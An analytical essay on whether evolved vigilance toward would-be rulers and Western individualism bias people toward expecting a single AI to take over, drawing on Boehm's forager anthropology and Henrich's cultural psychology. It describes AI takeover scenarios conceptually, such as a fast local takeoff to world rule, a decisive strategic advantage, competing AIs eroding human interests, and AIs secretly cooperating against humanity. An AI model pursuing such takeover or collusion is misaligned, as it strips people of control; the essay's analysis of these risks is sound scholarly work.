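# Do human intuitions about a single agent seizing control bias expectations of AI takeover?

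## The claim that people are biased toward expecting a single takeover

People may overestimate the chance that one artificial intelligence (AI) will take over the world because human minds evolved to watch for anyone trying to rule their small group. Magnus Vinding, who writes mostly about ethics and how to reduce future suffering, proposed this idea in a short February 2021 essay, *Two biases relevant to expected AI scenarios*. The essay presents it as one of two reasons to re-examine a popular picture of the future of AI. Anthropologists call a group member who tries to dominate the others an *upstart*, so the idea can be called the upstart-vigilance hypothesis.

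### The scenario and its vocabulary

In a *single-agent takeover*, one AI system, or one actor using AI, gains control over everyone else. The route that writers discuss most is a *local takeoff*, or FOOM, in which one AI project's capabilities rise very fast and leave the rest of the world behind. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson 2017) describes how this would go, though its author, the economist Robin Hanson, doubts that it will happen. A small team runs one AI system, and both are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big improvement to the system's architecture. With the better system it quickly finds several more, while other AI teams improve much less. Soon the system outperforms the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as stealing resources or innovation itself. It uses that advantage to gather resources until it outweighs the world economy, and so in effect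 it rules. In Hanson's account, the whole process takes hours to months.

He also argues that to expect a single takeover, a person must think that a team which starts out small could outpace everybody else combined, including other teams like it. It is not enough to think that machines will soon become far smarter than people, or that a world full of smart machines would grow much faster than ours does. Vinding (2022), in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, makes the same distinction. Growth could be very fast and still be spread across a whole economy of machines that advance together, which he finds "considerably more likely". The alleged bias would then affect whether people expect growth to be local, meaning concentrated in one team, and could leave their views about its speed unchanged.

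The winner of a local takeoff would hold a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Pivocajs, Leo and Pablo (2020) define in their Effective Altruism Forum entry as a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". They add that the advantage depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that could have enabled someone to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

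The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term *singleton* covers more than AI. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spread until everyone had reason to follow it. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and he pointed to the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and states to international institutions. Someone can agree with all of this without expecting an AI takeover, so belief in an eventual singleton is poor evidence of the bias.

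In a *multipolar outcome*, several AI systems or groups hold power and none controls the rest. This can also end in catastrophe. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026), an openly speculative blog post, describes one way this could happen. In its scenario, developers manage to give most AIs aims that favour human beings, but the AIs then compete. A system that puts part of its effort into helping people expands more slowly than one that puts everything into expansion, so over time the helpful systems either drift from their original aims or lose ground. The future ends up with systems that have no use for people, though no single system ever seized power.

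Even with these definitions, it can be hard to count the agents in a takeover. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how large numbers of AI agents, such as copies of one base system or the AIs running a fully automated corporation, might coordinate so closely that they form a "group agent" with aims distinct from those of its members. It is unclear whether a takeover by such a corporation would count as the work of one agent or of thousands. Beren classifies *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a narrative, as a singleton story, although in one branch, as Beren describes it, the leading AI makes a deal with its Chinese rival and the two split the world. Researchers measuring how often people expect a single agent would have to decide in advance how to classify such cases.

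### Vinding's argument

The essay is brief, and its reasoning comes to four steps.

1. Human minds are alert to upstarts. Vinding takes this from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who holds that people evolved in egalitarian groups whose ordinary members jointly held down would-be rulers, an arrangement Boehm calls a *reverse dominance hierarchy*. On Vinding's reading, the mind may even contain specialised modules for spotting the danger.
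2. Western minds, in addition, give single persons too much credit. Here the source is Joseph Henrich, who describes a Western habit of attributing inventions to heroic inventors when the real work consists of many small contributions. Vinding calls this an *individualism bias*.
3. The AI future that people expect has the same shape: one entity innovates its way to control over everything.
4. The expectation may therefore owe something to what Vinding calls "forager-age intuitions", and may not rest on good reasons alone.

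Vinding calls the biases "putative", and his conclusion is conditional. If we have such modules, and if our expectations follow their pattern, we should at least wonder where the expectations come from. He says that dismissing FOOM on these grounds would clearly be a mistake, and asks for somewhat more scepticism and a second look. He also says that there are stronger and more direct reasons for doubt, many of which he has collected. *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* (Vinding, 2017) points to more than thirty authors, though he warns that he does not accept everything they argue. He was therefore sceptical of local takeoff years before he wrote about the biases. This doesn't count against the essay, but it suggests that the biases were not what persuaded him, and a reader who finds the direct arguments weak may not be persuaded by the biases alone.

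Vinding's essay also includes one direct argument against local takeoff. Vinding thinks the single-entity picture is especially suspect because it conflicts with what we know about innovation, which advances through countless small insights and tools spread across many people. If that is right, it counts against local takeoff wherever our intuitions come from. To judge what the bias itself contributes, we have to set this argument aside, and the essay's case looks much weaker without it.

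Vinding's essay cites no experiment or survey on what people think about AI. It draws on one book about forager politics and another about cultural psychology, then extends their ideas to AI based on a resemblance between two patterns. But the single-winner picture also resembles other things. Hanson compares local takeoff to a scenario in which the first team to build an atomic bomb had the resources to conquer the world with it. Someone who grew up on the history of the Manhattan Project could therefore come to expect a single winner without relying on intuitions from the Stone Age.

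Vinding calls the individualist bias "much more culturally contingent" and expects it to be strongest in Western minds, whereas an evolved alertness to upstarts should appear more or less everywhere. The two biases could add up in a Western reader, as he supposes, but either could also explain by itself why that reader pictures a single agent. A survey that found the picture to be common among Americans would fit both accounts equally well, so it could not show whether evolution played a part.

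The two biases also apply to different parts of Hanson's scenario, in which a small team out-invents the world and its system then rules the world. The myth of the heroic inventor would make the inventing seem natural. Vigilance toward upstarts would make the ruling seem natural, or at least worth worrying about. Vinding's summary, in which one entity innovates its way to a takeover, combines the two parts, but a person might accept one and reject the other.

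Vinding also shifts between two claims about what the biases do. He first says they risk raising our estimates of the chance of FOOM. By the end, he suggests that people give their attention to individual AI systems and neglect institutions, partly because our species had no large-scale systemic problems to think about for almost all of its history. These errors are separate, because someone might correctly give local takeoff a 5% chance and still spend every working hour on it, neglecting everything else. Even that could be sensible if the stakes are high enough. Evidence that people dwell on a single rogue machine would support the claim about attention, but it would not show whether anyone has the probability wrong.

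### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

The upstart-vigilance hypothesis is about how many agents people expect to be involved in an AI takeover. Writers also argue about whether people wrongly expect AI to be domineering and whether they fear it too much. It is easy to mistake evidence on either question for evidence about the number of agents.

Several writers in 2026 report that AI is usually pictured as a single agent. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) describes a field whose horizon is "dominated by the image of a single, superintelligent agent", and notes that even forecasters build their scenarios around the date of *the* first artificial general intelligence, as if there could be only one. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) traces the image of "a single, titanic mind" back over decades and calls it almost certainly wrong. Beren thinks that most discussion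 of AI assumed a singleton, at least until recently. Their agreement is some evidence that the picture is common, but the first two reports come from its critics, who have some reason to present it as the orthodoxy. All three also describe people who write about AI or build it. If the habit is specific to those people, an evolved human disposition is unlikely to be its cause.

Expecting an AI to *want* to dominate is different from expecting a single AI to take over. The psychologist Steven Pinker has written an essay questioning why we think robots will turn on us. Another psychologist argued similarly in Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) that aggression is a complicated adaptation that does not automatically accompany intelligence, so a very powerful AI could have the temperament of a panda. Even if that is right, we cannot infer from it how many powerful AIs there will be. *The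 Selfish Machine* examines an argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks that AI systems in a competitive economy will vary, differ in how well they succeed and pass on their traits. On this argument, those are the minimal conditions for natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures that seek dominance. The conclusion is a population of domineering AIs rather than a single ruler.

A person can also expect a single AI to take control without expecting it to act like a domineering human. Bostrom imagines a machine singleton that only enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and that the inhabitants hardly notice. A common argument for expecting AI to seek power is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power and survival useful. This argument does not assume a domineering temperament, so a person who expects a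 takeover because of it is not necessarily attributing human ambition to a machine.

Another claim is that people overrate the danger of AI in general. The psychologist in Quillette attributes this to an evolved wariness of strangers, which makes us assume that an unknown mind means us harm, and cites fear of ghosts and aliens as other examples. Hanson's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) similarly likens fear of AI to the "othering" of unfamiliar human groups. Both accounts seem similar to upstart vigilance, but the psychologist's makes quite different predictions. An upstart is someone the group already knows, while the feared stranger comes from outside. The psychologist also holds that wariness should grow with the strangers' apparent strength, so that the tracks of twenty people frighten us more than the tracks of one. A crowd of AIs should then alarm people more than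 a single AI does, and if it does, fear of strangers cannot explain why people picture a single one.

A bias toward expecting a single agent to seize control could even make people underrate the overall danger. Someone who pictures an AI catastrophe as one rogue machine may feel safe after learning that no AI is far ahead of the others, and never consider the slow erosion that Beren describes.

### What the hypothesis requires

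Upstart vigilance can explain what people expect of AI only if several things are true. One is that our ancestors lived in groups where would-be rulers were a recurring threat, over enough generations and with enough harm that people who noticed them early did better. Boehm's work bears on this condition.

For the claim to hold, the vigilance must also have survived as a disposition in people alive today. Modern dislike of strongmen does not settle whether it has, because citizens of a democracy learn to distrust strongmen at school and from the news, and would presumably do so without an inherited disposition.

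The disposition also has to transfer to machines. Any cues it evolved to detect came from people the observer knew personally, such as a man who boasts or bullies his neighbours. A hypothetical computer program gives none of these cues. Vinding bases the transfer on the similar structure of the two stories. A story may be enough to trigger the disposition, but he gives no evidence that it is.

Finally, the disposition must measurably change people's beliefs. It must raise the probability they give to a single-agent takeover, both in itself and relative to multipolar outcomes, since a general increase in pessimism would not count. The direction of the effect is less certain than it looks, because being alert to a threat differs from expecting it to succeed. In a reverse dominance hierarchy, the group unites to hold down anyone who tries to dominate it, so a mind that evolved under those conditions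 might watch keenly for a takeover and also assume that the group will stop it. Hanson relies on a similar assumption when he asks why law, competition, social norms and politics, which already restrain organisations far more powerful than any individual, should not continue to restrain those that use AI.

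## Forager equality and vigilance toward would-be rulers

In many societies of a few dozen to a few hundred members, people appear to live as political equals, even though the African great apes and people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states live in dominance hierarchies. To explain this, Christopher Boehm (1993) argued in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* that these small societies have a hierarchy too, in which the followers dominate their leaders.

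Earlier anthropologists had mostly explained this equality by circumstances. Morton Fried, for example, pointed out that nomads cannot accumulate much property, so nobody gets rich enough to rule. Boehm replies, in the extracts in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, that many egalitarian peoples are neither foragers nor nomads. Settled gardeners and herders can be egalitarian too. These peoples all live in small local groups and believe in equality, and Boehm concludes that they keep themselves equal on purpose.

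The upstart-vigilance hypothesis depends on Boehm being right about this. If poverty alone kept bands equal, nobody needed to watch for would-be rulers, and natural selection would not have favoured those who did. Boehm's inference has a gap, since equality could have different causes in different places. But he has good evidence that people go out of their way to humble successful neighbours, which poverty does not explain.

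### How a group holds down an upstart

The most detailed description is of the !Kung, Kalahari foragers whom the anthropologist Richard Lee studied. In Boehm's (1999) retelling in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, a !Kung hunter who has killed a large animal sits down in silence until someone asks what he saw. He answers that he is no good at hunting and saw nothing, or maybe just a tiny animal. The other man smiles because he now knows that the kill is big. When the others go to fetch the meat, they complain loudly that the hunter has dragged them out for a pile of bones.

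A !Kung healer told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants, and that "someday his pride will make him kill somebody". So people call his meat worthless to cool his heart.

The !Kung also have a rule that limits the best hunters' control over their kills. The owner of the first arrow to hit the animal gets the credit and has to share out the meat. Since the men often trade arrows, the owner may not have been on the hunt. Boehm notes that such checks rarely apply to women, because the plants and small animals they bring home mostly feed their own families and earn less prestige.

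If mockery fails, the group can go further. A summary of Boehm's ideas on a SIUE teaching page lists sanctions from mildest to most severe: cool greetings, gossip, open disobedience, ostracism, desertion, expulsion and execution. In a desertion, the group walks away from the bossy leader.

The 1993 article lists several killings. Some Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, another Australian people, got rid of a quarrelsome man reputed to have strong magic by handing him over to a vengeance party from a neighbouring group. In South America, the Yaruro killed a "chief" who had made his own deals with outsiders. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, a single man could carry out such a killing by stealth, at little risk to himself. Boehm observes that a community can kill a domineering man quite easily when he has no bodyguards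 or loyal police, although it is harder where his clan will seek revenge.

Such killings are the exception. In Boehm's account, most control is preventive, because a man inclined to bully others knows how they will react and usually restrains himself. A visitor may therefore see only modest people being polite to one another.

### How good the evidence is

Boehm's 1993 survey covered tribes as well as bands, so it was not limited to foragers. For the book, he searched a substantial part of the world's ethnography for reliable reports of groups controlling upstarts. He reports that several hundred studies of foragers yielded only a few detailed accounts of an open political crisis, and descriptions as full as Lee's are rare. The Netsilik of the Canadian Arctic executed a shaman who had begun to dominate them, but the source records little more than that. Two of the most detailed accounts of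 how a group puts down an upstart are about anthropologists who behaved badly: Boehm himself, among the Navajo in 1961, and Jean Briggs, who lived as an adopted daughter with the Utku, another Arctic people.

He explains the shortage by pointing out that anthropologists typically stay for a year or two, so they will probably miss a crisis that happens once in a generation. They also speak the language imperfectly and have usually come to study something other than politics. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes a peaceful band hard to interpret. Its members may not try to dominate because the others would punish them, or because nobody much wants to. The killings are better evidence, since they show that people sometimes thought the danger was serious enough to kill a man. Even so, we can't tell from them how often upstarts appeared or how often they won, and we would need both figures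 to estimate how much an early warning helped our ancestors.

Boehm also uses the word *upstart* very broadly. It covers a man who hogs the meat or takes another man's wife by force, a leader who starts giving direct orders, a shaman who uses his supposed powers to get sex or goods, a repeat murderer, and someone who merely puts on airs. The category suits Boehm's purposes because all these people threaten the autonomy of others. But a man who steals a wife has not tried to govern the band, and a band that kills a murderer may simply want to stop the murders. Attempts to rule the whole group must therefore have been rarer than the total number of upstarts suggests, and only those attempts resemble a single-agent takeover by AI.

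### Does Boehm propose a mental module?

Vinding wonders whether we have specialised mental modules for spotting upstarts. This idea appears to be his own extension of Boehm's theory. In the last chapter of his book, Boehm attributes modular theories to other researchers, chiefly Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. He finds their model of the mind useful but warns that the brain may not be divided so neatly. He allows that people may be disposed to detect cheaters and to form political coalitions.

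Boehm's own account, which he calls an *ambivalence model*, holds that people are innately inclined to dominate others, to submit to those who are stronger, and to resent being dominated. These dispositions conflict, so a man facing a bully is torn between giving in and fighting back. In an egalitarian band, the weaker members act together on their resentment and make the strong submit. Under a despot, fear outweighs resentment, and the same dispositions produce a very different society.

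Boehm writes that groups watch for likely dominators, and that both vigilance and occasional harsh punishment are needed to keep a band equal. But he describes vigilance as something a community practises, guided by shared moral values, while the inherited part is mainly the resentment. Someone can hate taking orders and still think it unlikely that anyone will try to give them. The upstart-vigilance hypothesis needs a disposition to look for a future ruler. Resentment is a reaction to an existing ruler, so it provides that disposition only indirectly.

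Some of Boehm's evidence comes from chimpanzees. At the Yerkes primate centre in the United States, the top male, Jimoh, was harassing a lower-ranking male who had courted one of his favourite females. A female called out in protest, others joined in, and Jimoh stopped. At Gombe, in Tanzania, chimpanzees once ganged up on a former top male called Goblin and drove him out, then let him back after he submitted to his successor. Boehm takes such episodes as signs that the dislike of being dominated is much older than our species. He thinks our last common ancestor with the African apes, perhaps 5 to 7 million years ago, already formed coalitions against bullies.

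There is stronger evidence that dominance and submission are inherited dispositions than that resentment is. A chimpanzee that grows up alone still shows fragments of dominant and submissive behaviour, which it cannot have learned from others. Boehm has no similar evidence for resentment. He concedes that it is hard to document, because submission can become so routine that any resentment is invisible. He would not object if a colleague treated resentment as a side effect of the wish to dominate.

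Boehm follows the biologist E. O. Wilson, for whom most so-called instincts amount to a readiness to learn a behaviour easily in the kind of environment where it evolved. He therefore does not think that an innate disposition makes people behave the same way everywhere. A child in a foraging band might learn very early to watch for boasters, while a child in a modern city inherits the same readiness but gets much less practice. This weakens Vinding's expectation that alertness to upstarts, unlike the Western focus on individuals, should depend little on culture, and it means that large differences between cultures would not refute Boehm.

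### If the past was not uniformly equal

Boehm holds that before about 12,000 years ago, humans were basically egalitarian and there were no dominators outside the family. He presents this as a major assumption, taken from the anthropologist Bruce Knauft, and supports it by treating recent nomadic foragers as a fair guide to those of the late Stone Age.

*The Evolution of Equality* (2024) questions that step. It argues that anthropologists, including Boehm, inherited a habit of stressing what forager societies have in common, as though foraging always led to the same social order. They then assumed that strong egalitarianism must have been innate in our early ancestors because it is common among modern foragers. That does not follow, because the foragers who survived into the twentieth century could share a trait as a result of conditions that people 50,000 years ago did not face.

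Boehm's book gives several reasons to suspect such differences. Today's foragers often live surrounded by other societies, in environments that have been fairly stable for as long as anyone has studied them. Stone Age foragers could live in the planet's best habitats, but their climate was much less stable. By one count Boehm cites, it reversed radically ten times between 128,000 and 78,000 years ago. From this, Boehm argues that Stone Age groups may have fought over territory more than modern ones do. If ecology could change how much they fought, it could presumably also change how they were governed. Where food was plentiful and stayed in one place, a family might control the best spot and gain power over its neighbours.

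Anthropologists who disagree about whether foragers were equal can also mean different things by "equal." Smith, Hill and colleagues (2010), in *Wealth Transmission and Inequality among Hunter-Gatherers*, measured how unequal several hunter-gatherer populations were in wealth, which they defined broadly, and how far parents passed it on to their children. Boehm instead asks who can give orders, and he distinguishes egalitarianism from actual equality on the first page of his preface. A !Kung band contains good hunters and bad ones, but it is egalitarian in Boehm's sense because the good hunters cannot turn their success into power. Unequal wealth therefore does not refute his theory, though it would be a problem for it if the advantages lasted for generations and brought political control.

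The equality Boehm describes is also limited because it often applies mainly to men. Boehm says so, and adds that men hold most of the power in virtually every kind of political unit. A woman in such a band could have less say than any of the men, even if the men were equals. The person most likely to control her life may have been a husband or father, and the threat of a man seizing control of the whole band could have mattered less to her.

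If ancestral societies varied, with some bands strictly egalitarian and others ruled by a few strong men, much of the upstart-vigilance hypothesis would still hold. People in both kinds of society had to deal with individuals who wanted to dominate them, and if Boehm interprets chimpanzee behaviour correctly, resentment of domination is older than either kind. But evolution would not have fitted the human mind to a single political setting in which resistance was always the best choice. A man who lived under a powerful bully with loyal friends often did better by keeping quiet. Selection would therefore have favoured people who were alert to upstarts but could also tell when resistance was hopeless and give in.

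A varied past might suit the hypothesis better than the one Boehm describes, in which nearly every upstart lost. If some bands fell under the control of strong men, people had reason to expect that a takeover could succeed. That expectation would have been fairly accurate for a small Stone Age group, and any error would come from applying it to a world of billions.

### From noticing dominance to predicting a takeover

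Experiments with babies and toddlers can help show whether people recognise dominance before anyone teaches them about politics. A researcher might show a baby two cartoon figures, one much larger, trying to cross the same path, and measure how long the baby looks when one gives way. Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so if they look longer when the large figure yields, they probably expected it to win. With toddlers, the researcher can stage a contest between two puppets and see which one the child reaches for afterwards, and whether that choice changes when the winner knocks the loser down.

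Results of this kind would support the claim that people detect dominance early, and a toddler's dislike of a puppet that wins by force would fit well with the resentment Boehm describes. But they would not show whether people overestimate the chance of takeovers. A baby who expects the bigger figure to win is usually right, and a toddler who avoids a bully is expressing a preference about company, not making a forecast. Both cases also involve only two characters, one of which gets past the other, and neither takes control of a group. To support Vinding's claim, a researcher would have to show that people overestimate the probability of one individual rising to power over everyone else.

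Evolution could have led people to overestimate the chance that someone will try to seize power but underestimate the chance that he will succeed. A band member who overestimates an upstart's chances of winning will be tempted to submit, and if he does, the coalition that protects him loses a member. Suppose that the true chance of an attempt is 10% and that half of all attempts succeed, so the chance of a takeover is 5%. A suspicious band member might put the chance of an attempt at 20% and, because he trusts his friends, the chance of success at 25%. His two errors would cancel out, and his estimate of the chance of a takeover would be correct.

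### The cost of missing a tyrant

The best theoretical reason to expect a bias toward seeing upstarts is that missing a real one does much more harm than a false alarm. If a band mocks a harmless hunter, it hurts his feelings, but if it ignores a dangerous one, he may kill someone. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning *error management*, and we can use it to work out how suspicious a band member should be.

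Let *p* be the probability that a particular man is making a bid for power. Raising the alarm costs C_false if he is innocent, and staying silent costs C_miss if he is not. To keep things simple, assume that the correct responses cost nothing. The expected cost of raising the alarm is then (1 − *p*) × C_false, and the expected cost of silence is *p* × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

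(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss,

which we can rearrange to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a missed tyrant does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the band should raise the alarm whenever the chance of a real bid for power exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. Suppose five of 100 suspicious incidents are real bids. Raising the alarm every time produces 95 false alarms, or 95 units of harm, while staying silent every time produces five misses, or 100 units. The band should therefore raise the alarm every time, although it will be wrong in 95% of cases. With only four real bids, silence is better, because it does 80 units of harm and raising the alarm does 96.

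The simple version assumes that an alarm always works and does no harm when it is justified. But confronting a violent man is dangerous, and the group may lose. Suppose that an alarm does harm *c* whether or not it is justified, and that it prevents the harm from a real threat in only a fraction *s* of cases. Raising the alarm is then worthwhile when *p* > *c* / (*s* × C_miss). If a miss again does 20 times as much harm as an alarm, the threshold is 5% when resistance always works and 10% when it works half the time. When resistance works less than one time in 20, people do better not to resist, however probable the threat. The case for raising the alarm readily is therefore strongest where the group usually wins, as it does in Boehm's egalitarian bands, and such groups have the least reason to expect a takeover.

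This argument is about when people should act, and it does not imply that they should believe anything false. A householder can insure her home knowing that a fire is unlikely, because a fire would ruin her. Similarly, a band member with perfectly accurate beliefs could raise the alarm at a 5% risk, because he understands how harmful it would be to ignore a real threat.

A person with accurate beliefs even has an advantage over a biased one, because people use the same belief for many decisions. A man who believes that every successful hunter is a would-be tyrant may mock these hunters at the right moments, but he may also refuse to hunt with them or leave a good camp needlessly. Someone who knows that the risk is 5% can mock a successful hunter and still share his meat.

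The !Kung seem to manage a low threshold for action quite well, and nothing in Lee's description suggests that it distorts what they believe. Boehm describes the men who insult the meat as joking and deadly serious at once. They insult every good hunter's meat, yet they plainly do not think that every good hunter is about to kill someone. The healer talks about what might happen someday. If anything, treating every good hunter the same way spares the !Kung from having to judge each man.

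A low threshold for acting against would-be rulers could still distort beliefs about how common they are. The mind may not track probability and harm separately. If the simplest way for evolution to make people act on a 5% risk was to make them feel certain, they would act correctly on a mistaken belief. Prevention also hides the evidence that would correct an exaggerated fear. A band that mocks all its hunters and never has a tyrant cannot tell whether the mockery was necessary, so a man who thinks tyrants are everywhere will rarely see evidence that he is wrong. Both suggestions are plausible but would need to be tested. From the difference in harm between a missed tyrant and a false alarm, we can derive only the low threshold for action.

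### Lone upstarts and hostile groups

Even if people are too quick to expect a takeover, that doesn't explain why they would expect it from a single agent. Boehm's theory explains this less well than it may seem to. His upstarts are individuals, but one person is the easiest threat for a band to deal with. Even a strong man has to sleep, and the Hadza example shows that others could kill him by stealth with little risk. Nobody in a foraging band can have had anything like a decisive strategic advantage over the rest.

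An upstart becomes a serious danger when he has supporters. Boehm's remark about bodyguards implies this, and he says that in highly despotic kingdoms, fear of the ruler's loyal soldiers keeps people from rebelling. Both chimpanzees and people run to an ally for help when they are losing a fight. If our ancestors needed to spot the takeovers that might succeed, they should have paid at least as much attention to who was allying with whom as to any one man's ambition.

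Boehm's theory provides another reason to fear groups. In an egalitarian band, no individual is as powerful as the other members acting together. They can ridicule a man, drive him out or kill him, and if they are afraid of him they may plan it in secret. Boehm calls a united moral community "a fearsome adversary". A man with enemies in such a band would have benefited from noticing when conversations stopped as he approached. So the system that supposedly made people alert to upstarts also gave them a constant reason to be alert to hostile coalitions, even in generations when no serious upstart appeared.

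Bands probably had outside enemies as well, although it is less clear how far back this goes. Boehm cites the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley, who found no definitive evidence of massacres before the Neolithic, when farming began. Keeley did find older cemeteries in which many people had died of weapon wounds, apparently one at a time. Small raids or violence within the group could explain these deaths. Chimpanzees also attack neighbouring communities. If raids were common, foragers repeatedly faced danger from groups of armed strangers.

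Modern people readily suspect groups. A typical conspiracy theory is about a secret circle of plotters, even when it names a ringleader. If this suspicion also has evolutionary roots, then an evolved fear of takeover would not bias people toward expecting a single AI to seize control. Several AI systems secretly cooperating against humanity would fit the fear of coalitions at least as well as one rogue system fits the fear of upstarts.

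Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that people are vigilant toward both individual upstarts and alliances, and more so toward upstarts. That could be true, but Boehm does not compare the two. He claims that bands hold down individuals who try to dominate. He does not claim that people find individuals more threatening than alliances, and his account of how rulers keep power suggests that they should not.

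### When people want a strong leader

Another difficulty is that people do not always resist those who want to rule them. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* points out that hierarchy can help a group's members coordinate toward shared goals, but stresses that high rank also tempts people to dominate others for personal gain. Followers thus face a trade-off, and how they resolve it may depend on how badly they need a leader at the time.

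Boehm gives several reasons why people accept a ruler. They may be afraid, hope for protection and care, or feel grateful to a chief who hands out food and goods from the centre. Some identify with a leader who advances their nation's interests, and others are drawn by his charisma. People value protection more when they feel threatened, so a frightened group may tolerate or even want a domineering man just when he is in the best position to take over.

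People can expect a single AI to take control for different reasons, which makes it harder to infer an evolved disposition from their beliefs about AI. Someone who hopes that a wise and powerful machine will end war expects this outcome, as does someone who dreads it. Resentment of upstarts cannot explain the hopeful person's expectation, but a wish for a protector might. If the people who expect a single AI to take over were evenly split between hope and dread, vigilance toward would-be rulers could explain the expectation in at most half of them.

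The balance can also shift within one society. Boehm gives two examples from the United States, where belief in political equality is strong. For a time, Senator Joseph McCarthy intimidated the president, elected representatives and the press so badly that they dared not speak out against him. Some twenty years later, President Richard Nixon resigned when Congress was ready to impeach him for using federal agencies to his own political advantage. Boehm compares the silence about McCarthy to the way foragers may at first be cowed by a bully, and Nixon's fall to a band getting rid of its leader. Americans had much the same values and the same inherited nature on both occasions. An evolved dislike of domination may well have been at work each time, but people could not learn from it how powerful the man was or whether he would win.

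## Crediting individuals for history and invention

Someone who believes that great inventions come from single great minds could expect one AI project to take over the world, even without any evolved alertness to upstarts. Vinding takes the idea of this individualism bias from Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard. Henrich's book *The WEIRDest People in the World* is about people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Psychologists have mostly studied such people, and Henrich argues that this has misled them about everyone else.

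Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) report in *What Makes Us Smart?* that people in WEIRD societies generally make more *dispositional attributions*, which explain an act by a person's lasting traits. If a man shouts at a waiter, for example, an onlooker makes a dispositional attribution by blaming his bad temper rather than the loss of his job that morning. People in WEIRD societies tend to see a person as an independent decision-maker whose abilities, attitudes and preferences explain what she does. In some other societies, it is taboo to speculate about what people are thinking, and people judge a wrong by the act alone.

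In Mindscape's *Joe Henrich on the Weirdness of the West*, Henrich says he thinks people became WEIRD because the Church insisted that they stop marrying their relatives. Cousin marriage helps hold a clan together. People without a clan must find partners and allies among strangers, so they have more reason to care about a stranger's personal qualities. If Henrich is right, the Western focus on individuals took centuries to develop, which is very little time compared with the forager past that Boehm describes.

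### From the heroic inventor to the heroic machine

Besides the myth of the heroic inventor, Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a related belief among scientists, which they call the "myth of the heroic brain". It holds that humans are clever because of the algorithms or raw processing power in each individual brain. Henrich and Muthukrishna think that we are clever mainly because we learn from one another, and that most of what anyone knows comes from earlier generations.

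The myth of the heroic brain applies to AI even more directly than the myth of the heroic inventor, since algorithms and processing power are what AI developers improve. If invention required only good brains, a much better artificial brain would produce many more inventions, even if it had little contact with the rest of the world, and the first project to build one would need nothing from anyone else.

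Suppose that 100 of the world's 100,000 AI researchers work on the leading project. To match the other 99,900, each of them must be 999 times as productive as the average outsider, perhaps with the help of the project's own AI. Someone who believes in heroic inventors might accept this, because they think a genius can be worth any number of ordinary people. Someone who thinks researchers get most of their ideas from other researchers will find it harder to accept, because a team that far ahead would get little help from researchers outside it.

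Someone who expects one project to out-invent the rest of the world may not need a second bias to expect that project to take control. A project more capable than everyone else combined could probably take what it wanted, and people can infer this without any special fear of domineering individuals. The cultural account can therefore explain why people expect a single-agent takeover with one bias and one ordinary inference, without appealing to upstart vigilance.

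### The bull and the herd

In 1994, the psychologists Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared how Americans and Chinese people explain the same events. According to a summary in Morris, Menon and Ames (2001), *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency*, US newspaper reports of murders were more likely to stress the murderer's character, such as his "short fuse", while Chinese reports put more stress on his situation, such as his isolation from his community. Morris and Peng also asked people to explain why an individual shot forward as a group advanced on it, and why a soccer ball shot forward when another object struck it. Americans and Chinese people explained the individual's movement differently, but not the ball's. The difference therefore seems to lie in how they think about social life rather than in a general habit of looking at objects or at their surroundings.

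Menon and colleagues (1999) tested whether Chinese people make fewer dispositional attributions, which explain behavior by an agent's character, or make them about groups instead of individuals. Students in the United States and Hong Kong read about a badly adjusted employee who caused problems in his work group. The Americans were more likely to blame the employee's traits, and the Hong Kong students were more likely to blame the group's. This result is ambiguous because the group is also part of the employee's situation. So in another experiment, some participants read about a bull that charged a farmer, knocked him down and escaped, and others read the same story about a herd. Americans made more dispositional attributions about the bull, and Chinese participants made more about the herd. Chinese participants seem to have been willing to explain events by an agent's character, as long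 as the agent was a group.

The evidence is less consistent than these examples suggest. Kashima, Kashima and colleagues (2005), in *Culture, essentialism, and agency*, point out that in two of Menon's experiments, Hong Kong students blamed the individual and the group equally. They also cite one comparison of Americans with Koreans and another of Americans with Chinese people. In each, both groups inferred similar traits from the behaviour they saw. *Cultural Variations in Cognition* lists China among the places where people do not make the error of overrating personal traits, which is too strong a claim given these results.

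Kashima and colleagues surveyed 882 students in eight countries. Each student answered questions about one target: an individual, a family, a group of friends or a society. Some questions were about agency, meaning how far the student thought the target had beliefs, desires and intentions. Students in Australia, Britain, the United States, Belgium and Germany attributed more agency to individuals than to groups, while students in Hong Kong, Japan and Korea attributed about the same amount to both. But students in all eight countries were more inclined to attribute a fixed nature to individuals than to friendship groups or societies. Only about 20 to 35 students in each country answered questions about any one target, so the results for single countries are rough, though the broad contrast between regions rests on more people.

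These studies suggest that culture has more effect on how readily people see groups as agents than on whether they see individuals as agents. They therefore only partly support Vinding's claim. They make it plausible that a Western reader will overlook institutions and networks, but they do not show that anyone thinks a single person could outdo everybody else.

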